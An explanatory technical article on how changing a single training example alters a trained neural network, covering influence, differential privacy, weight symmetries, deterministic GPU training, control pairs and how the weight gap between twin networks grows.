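# How one changed training example alters a neural network, and how to detect it

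## What it means to train two networks on nearly the same data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets using a collection of examples. Suppose a researcher trains one network on a dataset, then trains another on the same dataset with one example changed. These are twin networks if they also share an architecture, starting numbers and settings. If everything else was held fixed, the changed example caused any difference between the trained twins. The idea is older than deep learning. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace it to statisticians of the 1970s and 1980s, who deleted observations from a regression to see which ones were shifting the fitted line.

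### How training works

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights, and θ stands for the whole list of them. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs match the targets in the examples. Gradient descent lowers it step by step: the procedure computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Going through the whole dataset for every step would cost too much, so practitioners use a mini-batch, a small selection of examples, each time:

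θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η/B) · Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ)

Here η is the learning rate (the step size), B is the number of examples in the batch, and ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i. An example directly changes the weights only in steps whose batch contains it. Any further effect arises because later steps start from slightly different weights.

Initialisation is the choice of starting weights, which are usually random. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Making two runs agree to the last digit takes precautions beyond fixing the seed, known as deterministic training. Fine-tuning is further training of a network after its first round, usually on a smaller dataset than the one used in that first round, which is called pretraining. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to it, often the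 ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The values the neurons produce on a given input are called activations.

### The counterfactual question, and who asks it

What would this network be if one example had been different? Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write the classical version as

Inf(z) = m(θ(D)) − m(θ(D without z)),

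where D is the dataset, z is the example, θ(D) is the list of weights that training on D produces, and m is any measurement of the trained network, for instance its loss on one test image. This quantity is the influence of z. If m simply returns the weights themselves, the result is what Hammoudeh and Lowd call Cook's distance, and it is the weight difference between the twins, written δ.

This question is the subject of data attribution, which tries to work out how much each training example contributed to a network's behaviour. Data attribution is used to find mislabelled data and to defend against poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples to steer particular predictions. The question also matters to researchers who study generalisation, that is, why networks do well on data outside the training set. If swapping one example for a fresh one from the same source hardly changes the network,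 then its loss on training examples must be close to its loss on examples kept out of training. This insensitivity to a swap is called algorithmic stability. Hardt and Recht (2021) discuss it in the generalisation chapter of *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, and *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) analyses a pair of training runs that differ by such a swap.

Privacy researchers want the difference to be small for a different reason. If one person's record visibly alters the network, an outsider may be able to infer the record from the network. The difference also matters for fairness. *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (2022) describes work by Black and Fredrikson on "leave-one-out unfairness", which concerns how stable a model remains when one training point is added or removed. For people who try to interpret networks by looking inside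 them, a twin pair is a test case in which the cause of the difference is known. That cause is rarely known at the start of model diffing, the comparison of two related networks to find what changed inside them.

### Removing, replacing, relabelling, adding

A researcher can make two training sets differ by one example by removing an example, adding one, or replacing one with another. Relabelling is a replacement that keeps the input and changes the target, such as marking a photograph "dog" instead of "cat". Privacy researchers call two datasets that differ in one of these ways neighbouring, or adjacent. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) notes that work in the field often does not specify which relation it means, since the choice is often irrelevant.

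Sometimes it matters a good deal. Differential privacy is a guarantee that a randomised training procedure M behaves almost alike on neighbouring datasets D and D′. For every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + τ,

where ε sets the strength of the guarantee and τ is a small allowance for failure (the privacy literature usually writes it δ). A replacement amounts to one removal plus one addition, and so, according to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a guarantee that covers replacement is roughly twice as strong as one with the same ε that covers only adding or removing. Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, showed that the gap is real in trained networks. They trained models repeatedly, choosing at random each time between a target record and its replacement, and then tried to tell from the finished model which of the two had gone in.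 The leakage could exceed what the add-or-remove accounting promised, while it stayed consistent with the accounting for replacement. For relabelled examples they picked the wrong label whose gradient pointed as nearly as possible against the gradient of the original, so the size of a relabelling effect depends on the new label as well as on the example.

Removing a record leaves the two datasets with different sizes, which *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) describes as somewhat inconvenient for model training. The paper avoids this with a "zero-out" relation, which replaces the record with a blank one so that the sizes match.

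### A case to solve by hand

The simplest model is a single constant c, fitted to a list of numbers by least squares. The loss is the sum of the squared gaps between c and each number. It has exactly one lowest point, where c equals the average. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 the fit is 15/5 = 3. Replace the 5 by a 10 and the fit becomes 20/5 = 4. In general, replacing x by x′ in a list of n numbers gives

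δ = (x′ − x)/n,

which here is (10 − 5)/5 = 1. With five thousand numbers in the list, the same replacement would move the fit by a thousandth.

The other edits give other answers. Removing the 5 leaves an average of 2.5, a shift of −0.5. Adding a 10 to the original five numbers gives 25/6, or about 4.17. (Relabelling and replacing coincide here, since each number is a bare target with no input attached.)

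Dividing by n reduces the effect of a single example in a large dataset, but the numerator has no upper limit. Replacing the 5 with 1,005 moves the fit by 200. Hammoudeh and Lowd explain that one outlier can move any least-squares fit arbitrarily far. They reproduce a textbook case in which a single stray point turns a line fitted to data from y = 2x until it is nearly perpendicular to its original position. Much of this sensitivity comes from the squared loss. The median of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 stays at 3 when the 5 becomes a 10. Even with one weight, then, the effect of an example depends on the example, the rest of the data and the training procedure.

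### Weights, computation and outputs

When the model is a constant, its weight and its output are the same number. In a network they are different, and the weights determine an internal computation, visible in the activations, that produces the outputs. Twins with exactly equal weights compute the same thing at every layer and give the same outputs. When the weights are not exactly equal, similarity in weights, activations or outputs implies very little about similarity in the other two.

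Take a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

f(x) = 3·ReLU(x) + 1·ReLU(−2x)

Suppose a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output has the weights (1, −2, 3, 1), with the incoming weights listed first. Swapping the two neurons changes the list to (−2, 1, 1, 3) but leaves the function unchanged, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The distance between the two weight vectors is √26, about 5.1, which is more than the length of either vector (√15, about 3.9), so the networks look unrelated when compared by their weights. A hidden layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 such orderings.

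Reordering also interferes with averaging the weights. The average of the two lists is (−0.5, −0.5, 2, 2), a network that outputs 0 at x = 1, where both originals output 3. This raises the loss. The largest such rise along the straight line between two networks' weights, measured above the weighted average of the losses at the two endpoints, is called the loss barrier. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) investigated a conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that most solutions found by gradient descent can be reordered so that no barrier remains between them.

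Shared initialisation, or starting both twins from identical weights, is meant to avoid the problem. Each neuron begins as an exact copy of the one in the same position in the other twin, so comparing them by position makes sense at least at the outset. Later evidence suggests that reordering is not why such pairs diverge. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) started image classifiers from identical weights, slightly perturbed the weights of one copy but not the data, and searched for the reordering that would best realign the pair after training. Realignment did not lower the barriers at all. They concede that a better matching method might still find a reordering that does, but they think this unlikely and conclude that the networks had come to differ in function.

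Two networks with the same outputs may not compute them the same way either. A network without nonlinear functions could multiply its input by 2 and then by 3, or by 6 and then by 1. For an input of 1, the output is 6 either way, but the hidden value is 2 in the first case and 6 in the second. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the full set of such alternatives for two-layer linear networks and showed that the hidden activations can take almost any form. They chose weights that perfectly solved a task linking items to places in a hierarchy, while the hidden activations formed the outline of an elephant when plotted. Two networks can also have the same hidden activations but different outputs, because their last layers weight those activations differently.

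*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) extends this to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. It describes a network's internal geometry with a table of how similar the hidden activations are for each pair of inputs. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the table, but other changes that preserve the function do: adding neurons whose contributions cancel, duplicating a neuron and splitting its outgoing weights between the copies, or scaling up a ReLU neuron's incoming weights while scaling down its outgoing weights to compensate. On the XOR task, where the output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, networks that computed the same function could have nearly uncorrelated tables, and networks that computed different functions could have highly correlated ones.

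These results show what is possible, mostly by constructing alternative weights for a fixed task. None of them involves changing a training example, and they don't show how much of this freedom would appear in twins that start from the same point. Some conditions also remove the freedom. Braun and colleagues proved that in their linear networks, the solutions with the smallest total squared weights all share one similarity table, which the training data determine. They also proved that a network robust to noise in its weights must use representations tied to the task. Robustness to noise in the inputs doesn't require this.

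*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) restores part of the link with a stricter definition of similarity, based on how well two representations serve to reconstruct the input. Similarity in this sense guarantees similarity for every task derived from the input. But two networks can perform the same task without being similar in this sense, because they can discard different irrelevant details. The guarantee concerns the information available in the hidden layer, whereas Braun and colleagues fix that layer and vary the weights applied to it, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

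Comparing outputs also has a weakness, because nobody can check them on every input. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) warns that agreement on one set of inputs may only mean that the inputs were easy, and that unusual inputs tend to reveal differences. Similarity of weights is not a reliable guide to behavior either. *Paradox in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports 53,956 pairwise comparisons among 329 image classifiers with the same architecture. Many pairs performed alike although their kernels (the small grids of weights that scan an image) had nothing in common, and many others behaved very differently with almost identical kernels. The study did not isolate the effect of one training example, but its results are reason enough to measure all of these things on a twin pair.

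### Why the simple formula fails in a deep network

The constant fit has one best answer, which any competent procedure will find, but the loss of a deep network has many low points, some of which correspond to different functions. Even very small models begin to show this. In *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks* (2021), where every model had the same training examples, pairs of linear models ended with almost the same weights despite different starting weights and heavy shuffling of the data. Pairs with a single activation unit sometimes ended with weights of opposite sign, but only when their starting weights differed. Shuffling the data alone never caused this. The classical derivation of influence functions, a standard shortcut for estimating an example's effect without retraining, assumes a single minimum.

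The path training takes towards the minimum also matters, as the constant fit shows. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) analyses a version in which the constant moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each number in turn. Two runs whose lists differ in one place are identical until they reach it and different at every step afterwards. Let the fraction be one tenth, and let a 10 again replace the 5. When the runs reach that number, a gap of 0.5 opens between them, and each later step multiplies the gap by 0.9. If the changed number comes last of the five, the final gap is 0.5; if it comes first, four more steps shrink the gap to about 0.33. Neither matches the gap of 1 that the formula gives, because one pass stops well short of the minimum. With enough passes and a learning rate that falls at a suitable pace, the order would stop mattering for a constant. This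 is not guaranteed for a deep network, where later steps can enlarge a gap as well as shrink it. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that multiplying one weight by 1.001 early in training is enough to produce a large difference in the final result.

Finally, training is noisy, so running it twice with the same architecture and dataset generally gives two different networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore treat each run as one draw from a distribution of possible networks. Changing one example shifts that distribution, but not necessarily its average. In a small regression problem they studied, removing one point moved the average prediction most, while removing another moved it only modestly but made the predictions far more variable from run to run. Which point had more influence depends on what one wants to know. *f-INE* (2025) describes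 a case where removing one example raises accuracy by 0.1% every time, while removing another raises it by 1% but only in one run out of ten. The average effect is the same, but removing the first is better for someone who retrains once, and removing the second is better for someone who retrains many times and keeps the best network.

A single twin pair is not enough to distinguish these cases. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, the number of networks needed grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes about four times as many training runs. Using the same fixed seed for both twins removes much of the visible noise, but the result then holds for that seed, and another seed may give a different result.

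## Building a pair that differs in one example only

To build a twin pair, a researcher chooses an example, decides how to change it, fixes every other source of variation, trains both networks, and then verifies that nothing else differed. Most of the work is in fixing the other sources of variation and verifying the result, because a pair with a mistake there looks normal. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained groups of 100 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs, and varied one source of randomness in each group. Networks that differed only in the order of their data disagreed, on average, on 10.6% of test images, compared with 10.7% when every source of randomness varied at once. If a researcher accidentally shuffles the data differently for each twin, the twins will therefore disagree about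 as much as two unrelated networks, whatever the effect of the changed example.

### Choosing the example

Suppose both twins reach the step where the changed example first appears with the same weights θ. One finds the original z there and the other finds a replacement z′. With plain gradient descent, the weight difference after that step is

δ = −(η/B) · (∇ℓ(z′) − ∇ℓ(z)),

where both gradients are those at θ. This only covers the first step, but it gives some reason to expect different results from different examples. A typical example has many near-copies in the dataset. Its gradient probably resembles that of its replacement, and the near-copies go on teaching whatever it taught. A rare example has fewer substitutes. A mislabelled one tends to have a large gradient once the network has learned enough to predict the correct label, so it may matter more late in training than at the start.

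Another option is to insert a marker, such as a made-up string of letters followed by a fixed answer. Since the string occurs nowhere else, the researcher can test its effect by giving it to both networks. A marker is the easiest choice for a first experiment, but it is the least like ordinary data, so the results may not carry over to ordinary examples. With any of these options, the researcher first needs to search the dataset for duplicates, since changing one of two copies leaves the other in place.

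The record should also include how many times the changed example appears and when, because timing affects how far the gap later grows. In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016) analysed two runs that start from the same weights and visit the same positions in the same order, on datasets of n examples that differ in one position. With one example per step, the chance that the changed example has been used by step m is at most m/n. With 50,000 images in batches of 512, one pass through the data (an epoch) takes about 98 steps, and the changed image appears, on average, about halfway through the first epoch. Summers and Dinneen trained for 500 epochs, so each image contributed to 500 updates, each time as one of 512 images in the batch.

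Language models are often at the other extreme. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 billion weights, trained for most of its run on batches of 4,718,592 tokens (words or fragments of words). Each batch holds 1,152 windows of 4,096 tokens, so a changed window supplies less than a thousandth of the averaged gradient, and it may appear only once during training.

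### Replacement against removal

Take ten examples, numbered 1 to 10, in batches of two, and change example 3.

| Step | Original | Replace 3 | Remove 3 | Keep the slot, zero weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 3, 4 | 3′, 4 | 4, 5 | (3), 4 |
| 3 | 5, 6 | 5, 6 | 6, 7 | 5, 6 |
| 4 | 7, 8 | 7, 8 | 8, 9 | 7, 8 |
| 5 | 9, 10 | 9, 10 | 10 | 9, 10 |

Replacing an example changes only the batch that contains it, whereas removing it also changes every later batch. Suppose ten examples are read in order, in batches of two, and example 3 is removed. Step 2 then uses examples 4 and 5 instead of 3 and 4, which has the same effect on the weights as replacing 3 with 5. Step 3 in effect replaces 5 with 7, and step 4 replaces 7 with 9. Only example 10 is left for step 5. Many data loaders drop an incomplete batch, in which case the model trained on the shortened dataset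 also takes one fewer step and never sees example 10 in that epoch. Shuffling makes the two runs differ even more, because the same seed generally puts nine items in an order unrelated to the one it gives for ten.

One twin then lacks example 3 and also sees everything after it in a different order. Summers and Dinneen's figures show how much a different order can change a network.

A researcher who wants to know what happens without example 3 can keep its slot in the batch and multiply its loss by zero, similar to the "zero-out" relation in the privacy literature. The first weight difference is then (η/2)·∇ℓ₃, which is the contribution of example 3 alone. This only works if the batch total is still divided by two. Some loss functions divide by the sum of the example weights, which is now one, so example 4 counts double. Multiplying the loss by zero also doesn't remove all of example 3's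 influence in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values using the average over the batch. Example 3 still contributes to that average unless the researcher also removes its input.

Replacement has its own drawback, because the result depends on 3′ as much as on 3. Drawing 3′ at random from the same source as the rest of the data at least makes it an ordinary example, and repeating the experiment with several replacements shows how much the choice of 3′ affects the result.

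A replacement text should also have the same number of tokens as the original. Donaghy and colleagues join their documents end to end and cut the result into windows of 4,097 tokens (one more than the model takes as input, because each token's target is the token after it). A replacement ten tokens longer than the original would then shift all later text by ten tokens relative to the window boundaries, which is the same problem that removal causes.

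### Fixing everything else

Both training runs must use the same starting weights, data order, augmentation (random cropping or flipping of images), dropout masks (neurons randomly switched off during a step), optimiser state and number of steps, and the hardware must add numbers in the same order.

The safest way to give both twins the same starting weights is to save the weights to a file and load it into both. The other random choices need more care because they often all draw from a single stream of random numbers, set by one seed. If the replacement image uses one more random number than the original, every later crop and dropout mask changes too. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* describes a training program with separate seeds for the starting weights, the data order and the augmentation. Fixing all three seeds produced the same network every time.

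Donaghy and colleagues use a more thorough remedy, a counter-based generator, which computes each random value directly from the seed and a position. It keeps no running state, so an extra draw in one place cannot affect any other. NVIDIA's *megatron datasets*, a guide for people who write data loaders, recommends a similar approach on a smaller scale, giving each item its own generator with a seed that depends on the epoch and leaving the global seed untouched.

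The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, and most optimisers keep running averages of past gradients. These averages start at zero in a new run, but twins that start from a saved checkpoint must both load the same averages and the same position in the data. In Donaghy and colleagues' setup, that position includes the number of documents already used from each source, the epoch counters, the random generator's state and any text left over from the last window.

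Both twins should use the same number of steps and learning-rate schedule, fixed in advance, with no early stopping, since it could end them at different points. Rules that react to the gradient are harder to handle, because a changed example could trigger one in only one twin. Over 80,957 steps, OPEN-1B's training scaled down an overly large gradient 343 times and skipped ten steps. Such a difference between the twins is a real effect of the change, so there is no reason to suppress it. But it also alters what the other examples in the batch contribute, so the training log should record it.

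### Nondeterminism on graphics processors

Even with every seed fixed, the same program can produce different weights on the same graphics processor (GPU). Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in single precision, the usual 32-bit number format. Adding 10⁻⁶ to 10⁸ and then subtracting 10⁸ gives 0, because rounding removes the small number. Subtracting 10⁸ from 10⁸ first and then adding 10⁻⁶ gives the correct answer, 10⁻⁶.

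Rounding alone does not make a run unrepeatable, though. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that repeatedly multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU gives identical bits every time. The order of the additions must also vary, as it does with atomic additions, where many parts of the GPU add to one running total in whatever order they finish. According to Qiang and colleagues, this happens in language-model training mainly in the gradient computation for attention, the operation that combines information from different positions in a text. Matrix multiplications have the problem only when the GPU splits a single sum between several blocks of work, and operations that treat each number separately never have it.

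The order can also change because the software picks a different routine. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that automatic tuners choose between routines according to the shape of the data, the hardware and measured speed. Two routines can give different results even if each is perfectly repeatable (Yang, 2026, *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*). Changing the number of GPUs can also change the results. Rhyner and colleagues got the same bits when they repeated a training run on two GPUs, but different results when they moved to four. The change affected 18 times as many output tokens in a 4-bit number format as in the more common 16-bit one.

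The remedy is to run both twins on the same hardware, with the same number of GPUs and the same software versions, and to switch on deterministic routines. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* distinguishes using deterministic routines from only fixing the seeds, which adds little overhead. For Megatron-LM, a widely used library for training language models, vLLM's *Reproducibility* lists the library's deterministic mode and three environment variables. NCCL_ALGO fixes how GPUs combine their results, NVTE_ALLOW_NONDETERMINISTIC_ALGO disables nondeterministic routines, and CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG makes matrix multiplication repeatable. *Reproducibility* also tells users to uninstall FlashAttention-3, a fast attention routine.

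In 2021 Summers and Dinneen put the cost of switching off nondeterminism in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network routines, at about 15% in speed. Recent figures depend on how much has to match:

- For attention gradients alone, Qiang and colleagues measured up to 37.9% lower throughput in FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode, and their own scheduling made that computation up to 1.28 times faster. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports that the deterministic modes of FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4 take 24% and 19% longer than the ordinary ones. With its own deterministic routine, a full training step of a model with a billion weights took within 0.5% of the usual time.
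- For whole training runs that repeat on an unchanged set-up, Rhyner and colleagues' survey of methods lists a cost of 2% for Megatron Core, the library at the heart of Megatron-LM.
- For results that also match across different numbers of GPUs and between AMD and NVIDIA hardware, Rhyner and colleagues' method adds 11.8–60.5% to the time of a step on larger inputs.
- For results that match across ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs, Donaghy and colleagues' training ran 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than an optimised version.

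If both models in a pair are trained on the same machine, training only has to be repeatable on that machine, so determinism no longer adds much overhead for most pairs. The overhead is higher for people who need to check a run on someone else's hardware.

### Training and verifying

During training, each twin should log the examples in each batch and a hash of its weights after each step. A hash is a short code computed from the weights, and it changes if even one bit of them changes. Loss curves are a poor substitute for hashes. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues argue in *OpGuard* that losses and gradient norms are too noisy to show why two runs diverged, so they compare runs bit by bit. Hashing at every step can be slow. It took Donaghy and colleagues about six seconds per step, mainly because their program first copied the weights off the GPU. Hashing at every step until the changed example first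 appears, and only occasionally afterwards, takes much less time and still catches most mistakes.

The hashes should agree at every step before the changed example appears and differ immediately after it. If they differ earlier, something else varied. If training uses plain gradient descent without batch normalisation, the first weight difference should also match the earlier formula for δ, apart from rounding.

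The twins should be identical until the changed example first appears, so a researcher can also train one network to that point, save its complete state and train both twins from there. This saves time when the example appears late, but the researcher can't detect whether separate runs would have diverged earlier.

### Three control pairs

Even in a verified pair, the difference between the two networks may have little to do with the example's content, because another small disturbance might have produced a similar difference. Three control pairs help to check this.

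**The identical pair** uses the same data and settings for both runs, so the difference between their final weights should be exactly zero. Any other result means that the set-up is not deterministic. The test is fairly sensitive, because *FoldAttention* found that nondeterministic attention routines gave bit-identical results when repeated on at most 8% of the input shapes it tried. The test only covers the configuration it runs on, so the identical pair should use the same machines and the same number of GPUs as the real pair.

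**The perturbed pair** trains on identical data, but one network receives a tiny numerical change. This measures how sensitive training is to any disturbance. Summers and Dinneen changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows. The resulting networks disagreed on 10.6% of test images, about the same as when every source of randomness varied. For a small language model, the disagreement was 17.7% with the single-weight change and 17.4% with every source of randomness varied. The same change altered none of the test predictions of linear models.

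Training length also affects how closely the effect of a nudge matches that of a new seed. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, multiplying one weight by 1.001 led to 5.14% disagreement after 128 epochs, compared with 5.19% for entirely different seeds. In short runs, the same nudge led to 7.0–7.5%, compared with about 8.5% for new seeds. Earlier nudges also had larger effects, so the fairest time to apply one is the step at which the changed example first appears in the real pair. All of these experiments changed weights, not data.

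**The random-replacement pair** replaces a different, randomly chosen example to show what any replacement would do. It is closer to the real pair than a nudge, because the replaced example returns in every epoch while a nudge happens once. Choosing this example from the batch in which the real one first appears makes both replacements first take effect at the same training step.

If the two networks in the real pair disagree on about a tenth of test images, and so do the two in the perturbed pair, the overall disagreement is almost no evidence of the example's effect. A narrower measurement, such as the loss on the example itself or the response to an inserted marker, might still show an effect if the result for the real pair stands out from the results for the random-replacement pairs. Judging whether it does requires several pairs of each kind and a sound statistical comparison.

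### Checklist of failures

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Removing the example without keeping its slot | Batch logs differ at every later step, and the twin may finish early |
| Dividing by the sum of the weights after setting one to zero | The first weight difference is not (η/B)·∇ℓ(z) |
| Using a replacement text of another length | Document order matches, but the contents of later windows differ |
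| Drawing all random choices from one shared stream | Unchanged examples get different crops or dropout masks after the change |
| Leaving a nondeterministic routine switched on | The identical pair has a nonzero difference, which varies between repeats |
| Training the twins on different hardware, GPU counts or software versions | Each twin repeats exactly, but the two differ before the changed example appears |
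| Loading the optimiser's state into only one twin | Starting weights match, but the hashes differ after the first step |
| Stopping early or skipping a step in one twin | The twins' step counts or skip logs differ |
| Training on an old cached copy of the dataset | The real pair's weight difference is exactly zero at the end |
| Missing a duplicate of the changed example | Both twins do equally well on the example, and a search of the dataset finds the copy |

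## How the gap between the two networks grows during training

Once the changed example has made the twins' weights differ, the gap between them changes at every step. This happens even when both twins train on the same batch, because they compute their gradients at slightly different weights. Some steps shrink the gap and others widen it, depending on the shape of the loss around the two networks.

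### The recursion for the weight difference

Let θ be the original network's weights at some step and θ + δ the weights of its twin, which trains on z′ in place of z. Write g(θ) for the average gradient over a batch. If the batch does not contain the changed example, the original moves from θ to θ − η·g(θ), and the twin moves from θ + δ to θ + δ − η·g(θ + δ). Subtracting the first result from the second gives the new gap:

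δₜ₊₁ = δₜ − η·(g(θₜ + δₜ) − g(θₜ))

For a small δ, the change in the gradient is approximately Hδ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the batch's loss. It records the curvature, or how sharply the loss bends in each direction. Substituting it gives

δₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηHₜ)·δₜ,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. When the batch does contain the changed example, the twins' gradients also differ because their data differ. This adds the same term that opened the gap in the first place:

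δₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηHₜ)·δₜ − (η/B)·(∇ℓ(z′) − ∇ℓ(z))

The last term is a kick, which the twin receives each time the changed example comes up. Between kicks, only the curvature matters. With a single weight, H is just a number, and each step multiplies the gap by 1 − ηH. For η = 0.1:

| Curvature | Factor per step | A gap of 1 after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.00003 |
| 0.001 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |
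| −0.5 | 1.05 | 131 |
| 21 | −1.1 | 13,781 |

With curvature 1, the loss is shaped like a bowl. The network higher up the side is on a steeper slope, so it takes a longer step and the gap closes. The constant fit has this curvature if its loss is half the squared gap, which is why its gap was multiplied by 0.9 at each step. With curvature −0.5, the loss is shaped like the top of a hill, and the slopes lead the two networks away from each other. With curvature 21, the loss is also a bowl, but so steep that every step overshoots the bottom and lands higher on the other side.

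Nearly flat directions also let the effects of repeated kicks add up. If the changed example returns once every 100 steps, almost nothing remains of one kick when the next arrives in a direction with curvature 1. With curvature 0.001, 99% of it remains, so equal kicks accumulate until the gap is about 100 times the size of a single kick.

A real network has as many directions as it has weights, and its Hessian changes at every step, so a gap can shrink in one direction while it grows in another. Kwok and colleagues derive the same factor, I − ηH, for a small change to the weights, and point out that the gap can grow exponentially if this factor keeps stretching it. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent and a small δ. With common optimisers such as momentum and Adam, the twins' running averages of past gradients also differ, so a full recursion has to track those differences along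 with the weights.

### What theory guarantees

Nobody knows the curvature along a training run in advance, but a worst case is enough for an upper limit. Hardt and colleagues assume that the gradient on a single example never has a length above L, and that moving the weights by some distance changes this gradient by at most β times that distance. With one example per step, a kick then adds at most 2ηL to the gap, and the curvature lies between −β and β. Averaged over random data orders, the distance between the twins after T steps is at most:

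| Loss | Largest factor per step | Learning rate | Limit on the average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex (curvature at least γ > 0) | 1 − ηγ | constant, at most 1/β | 2L/(γn) |
| Convex (curvature never negative) | 1 | at most 2/β | (2L/n)·Σηₜ |
| Non-convex | 1 + ηₜβ | at most c/t, never rising | (2L/(β(n − 1)))·(T/t₀)^(βc), if the twins are still identical at step t₀ |

Multiplying any of these limits by L also limits how much the twins' losses differ, on average, on any one example.

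When the loss is strongly convex, the limit on the gap between the two networks does not depend on the number of training steps, because each difference introduced by the changed example fades before many more can accumulate. The proof also requires the weights to stay within a bounded region. When the loss is convex but not strongly convex, these differences may not fade, but later steps do not amplify them. At a constant learning rate of 0.01, each use of the changed example widens the gap by at most 0.02L, where L is the maximum size of the gradient on any one example. Ten epochs therefore give a limit of 0.2L, whatever the size of the dataset. More data lowers the limit only if the sum of the step sizes grows more slowly than the dataset.

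Neural networks belong in the last row, where the learning rate has to fall quickly. If β = 0.5 and c = 2, then βc = 1, and a gap that opens at step 100 can grow at most a hundredfold by step 10,000. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, the worst-case growth over the same steps would be 1.05⁹⁹⁰⁰, a number with 210 digits.

The proof also uses the limit given earlier, a chance of at most t₀/n that the changed example appears by step t₀. If it does appear that early, the proof simply assumes the largest possible difference in loss, which is 1 for a loss between 0 and 1. A later t₀ makes this bad case more likely but leaves less time for growth in the good case. Choosing t₀ to balance the two gives

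ε ≤ (1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1) · (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1)),

where ε is the limit on the average difference in loss. With βc = 1, it grows like √T/n.

This argument does not work for full-batch gradient descent, because every step uses every example and the changed one therefore affects training from the first step. Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable form of stability for it in the non-convex case. Ordinary neural network training also breaks some of the assumptions. The gradients of ReLU networks jump, so no finite β covers them everywhere, and few practitioners reduce the learning rate as fast as c/t. The limits are also averages over data orders, so a particular pair of networks can exceed them.

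In theory, weight decay and gradient clipping should keep twins closer together. Weight decay shrinks every weight at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a constant μ, which replaces β with β − μ in the limits. Clipping large gradients lowers L. Hardt and colleagues leave momentum as an open question, because it makes convex optimisation less robust to noise.

### Twins with one replaced example

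Hardt and colleagues also trained real twins, which gave the most direct measurements of how the gap grows when one training example differs. They removed a random example from the training set, then made a second dataset by replacing another random example with the removed one. They trained one network on each dataset, using the same seed. They recorded the distance between the twins' weights in each layer every 100 updates, and the training and test errors once per epoch.

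They did this on four datasets:

- MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a small network of two convolutional layers (layers that scan an image with small grids of weights) and one fully connected layer.
- CIFAR-10, with three convolutional layers, a constant learning rate, and no weight decay, dropout or augmentation.
- ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, with the AlexNet architecture. This network needed augmentation, regularisation and dropout to perform reasonably.
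- The Penn Treebank, a text of 929,000 training words, with a two-layer recurrent network, which reads the text one word at a time.

The distance grew sub-linearly, slowing as training went on, even where the theory allowed exponential growth. It also tended to rise and fall with the generalisation gap (the difference between training and test error), although the theory does not require this. A network can have a small generalisation gap while its weights are far from its twin's.

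The timing of the replaced example mattered most on ImageNet, where the two networks diverged considerably more when it came at the beginning of each epoch than when it came at the end. After the first epoch, both orderings had used the example equally often, so the most likely explanation is how much the networks had trained before first using it.

These experiments didn't include a comparison pair of networks that differed only by a meaningless disturbance of similar size, so they don't show how much of the distance was specific to the changed example. Hardt and colleagues mention a shared seed but not deterministic GPU routines, so rounding differences may also have added to the distance.

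### How little it takes

The one-weight nudges described earlier change far less than a changed example does, but they still lead to very different networks. Summers and Dinneen tracked two networks on CIFAR-10 that initially differed by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in one weight. Their test accuracies were 25.56% and 25.74% after one epoch, 31.12% and 33.45% after two, and 30.85% and 41.27% after three. By the end of training, the accuracies were almost equal again, at 90.0% and 90.12%. Similar accuracy does not mean that the gap has closed, because networks trained this way still disagree on about a tenth of the test images.

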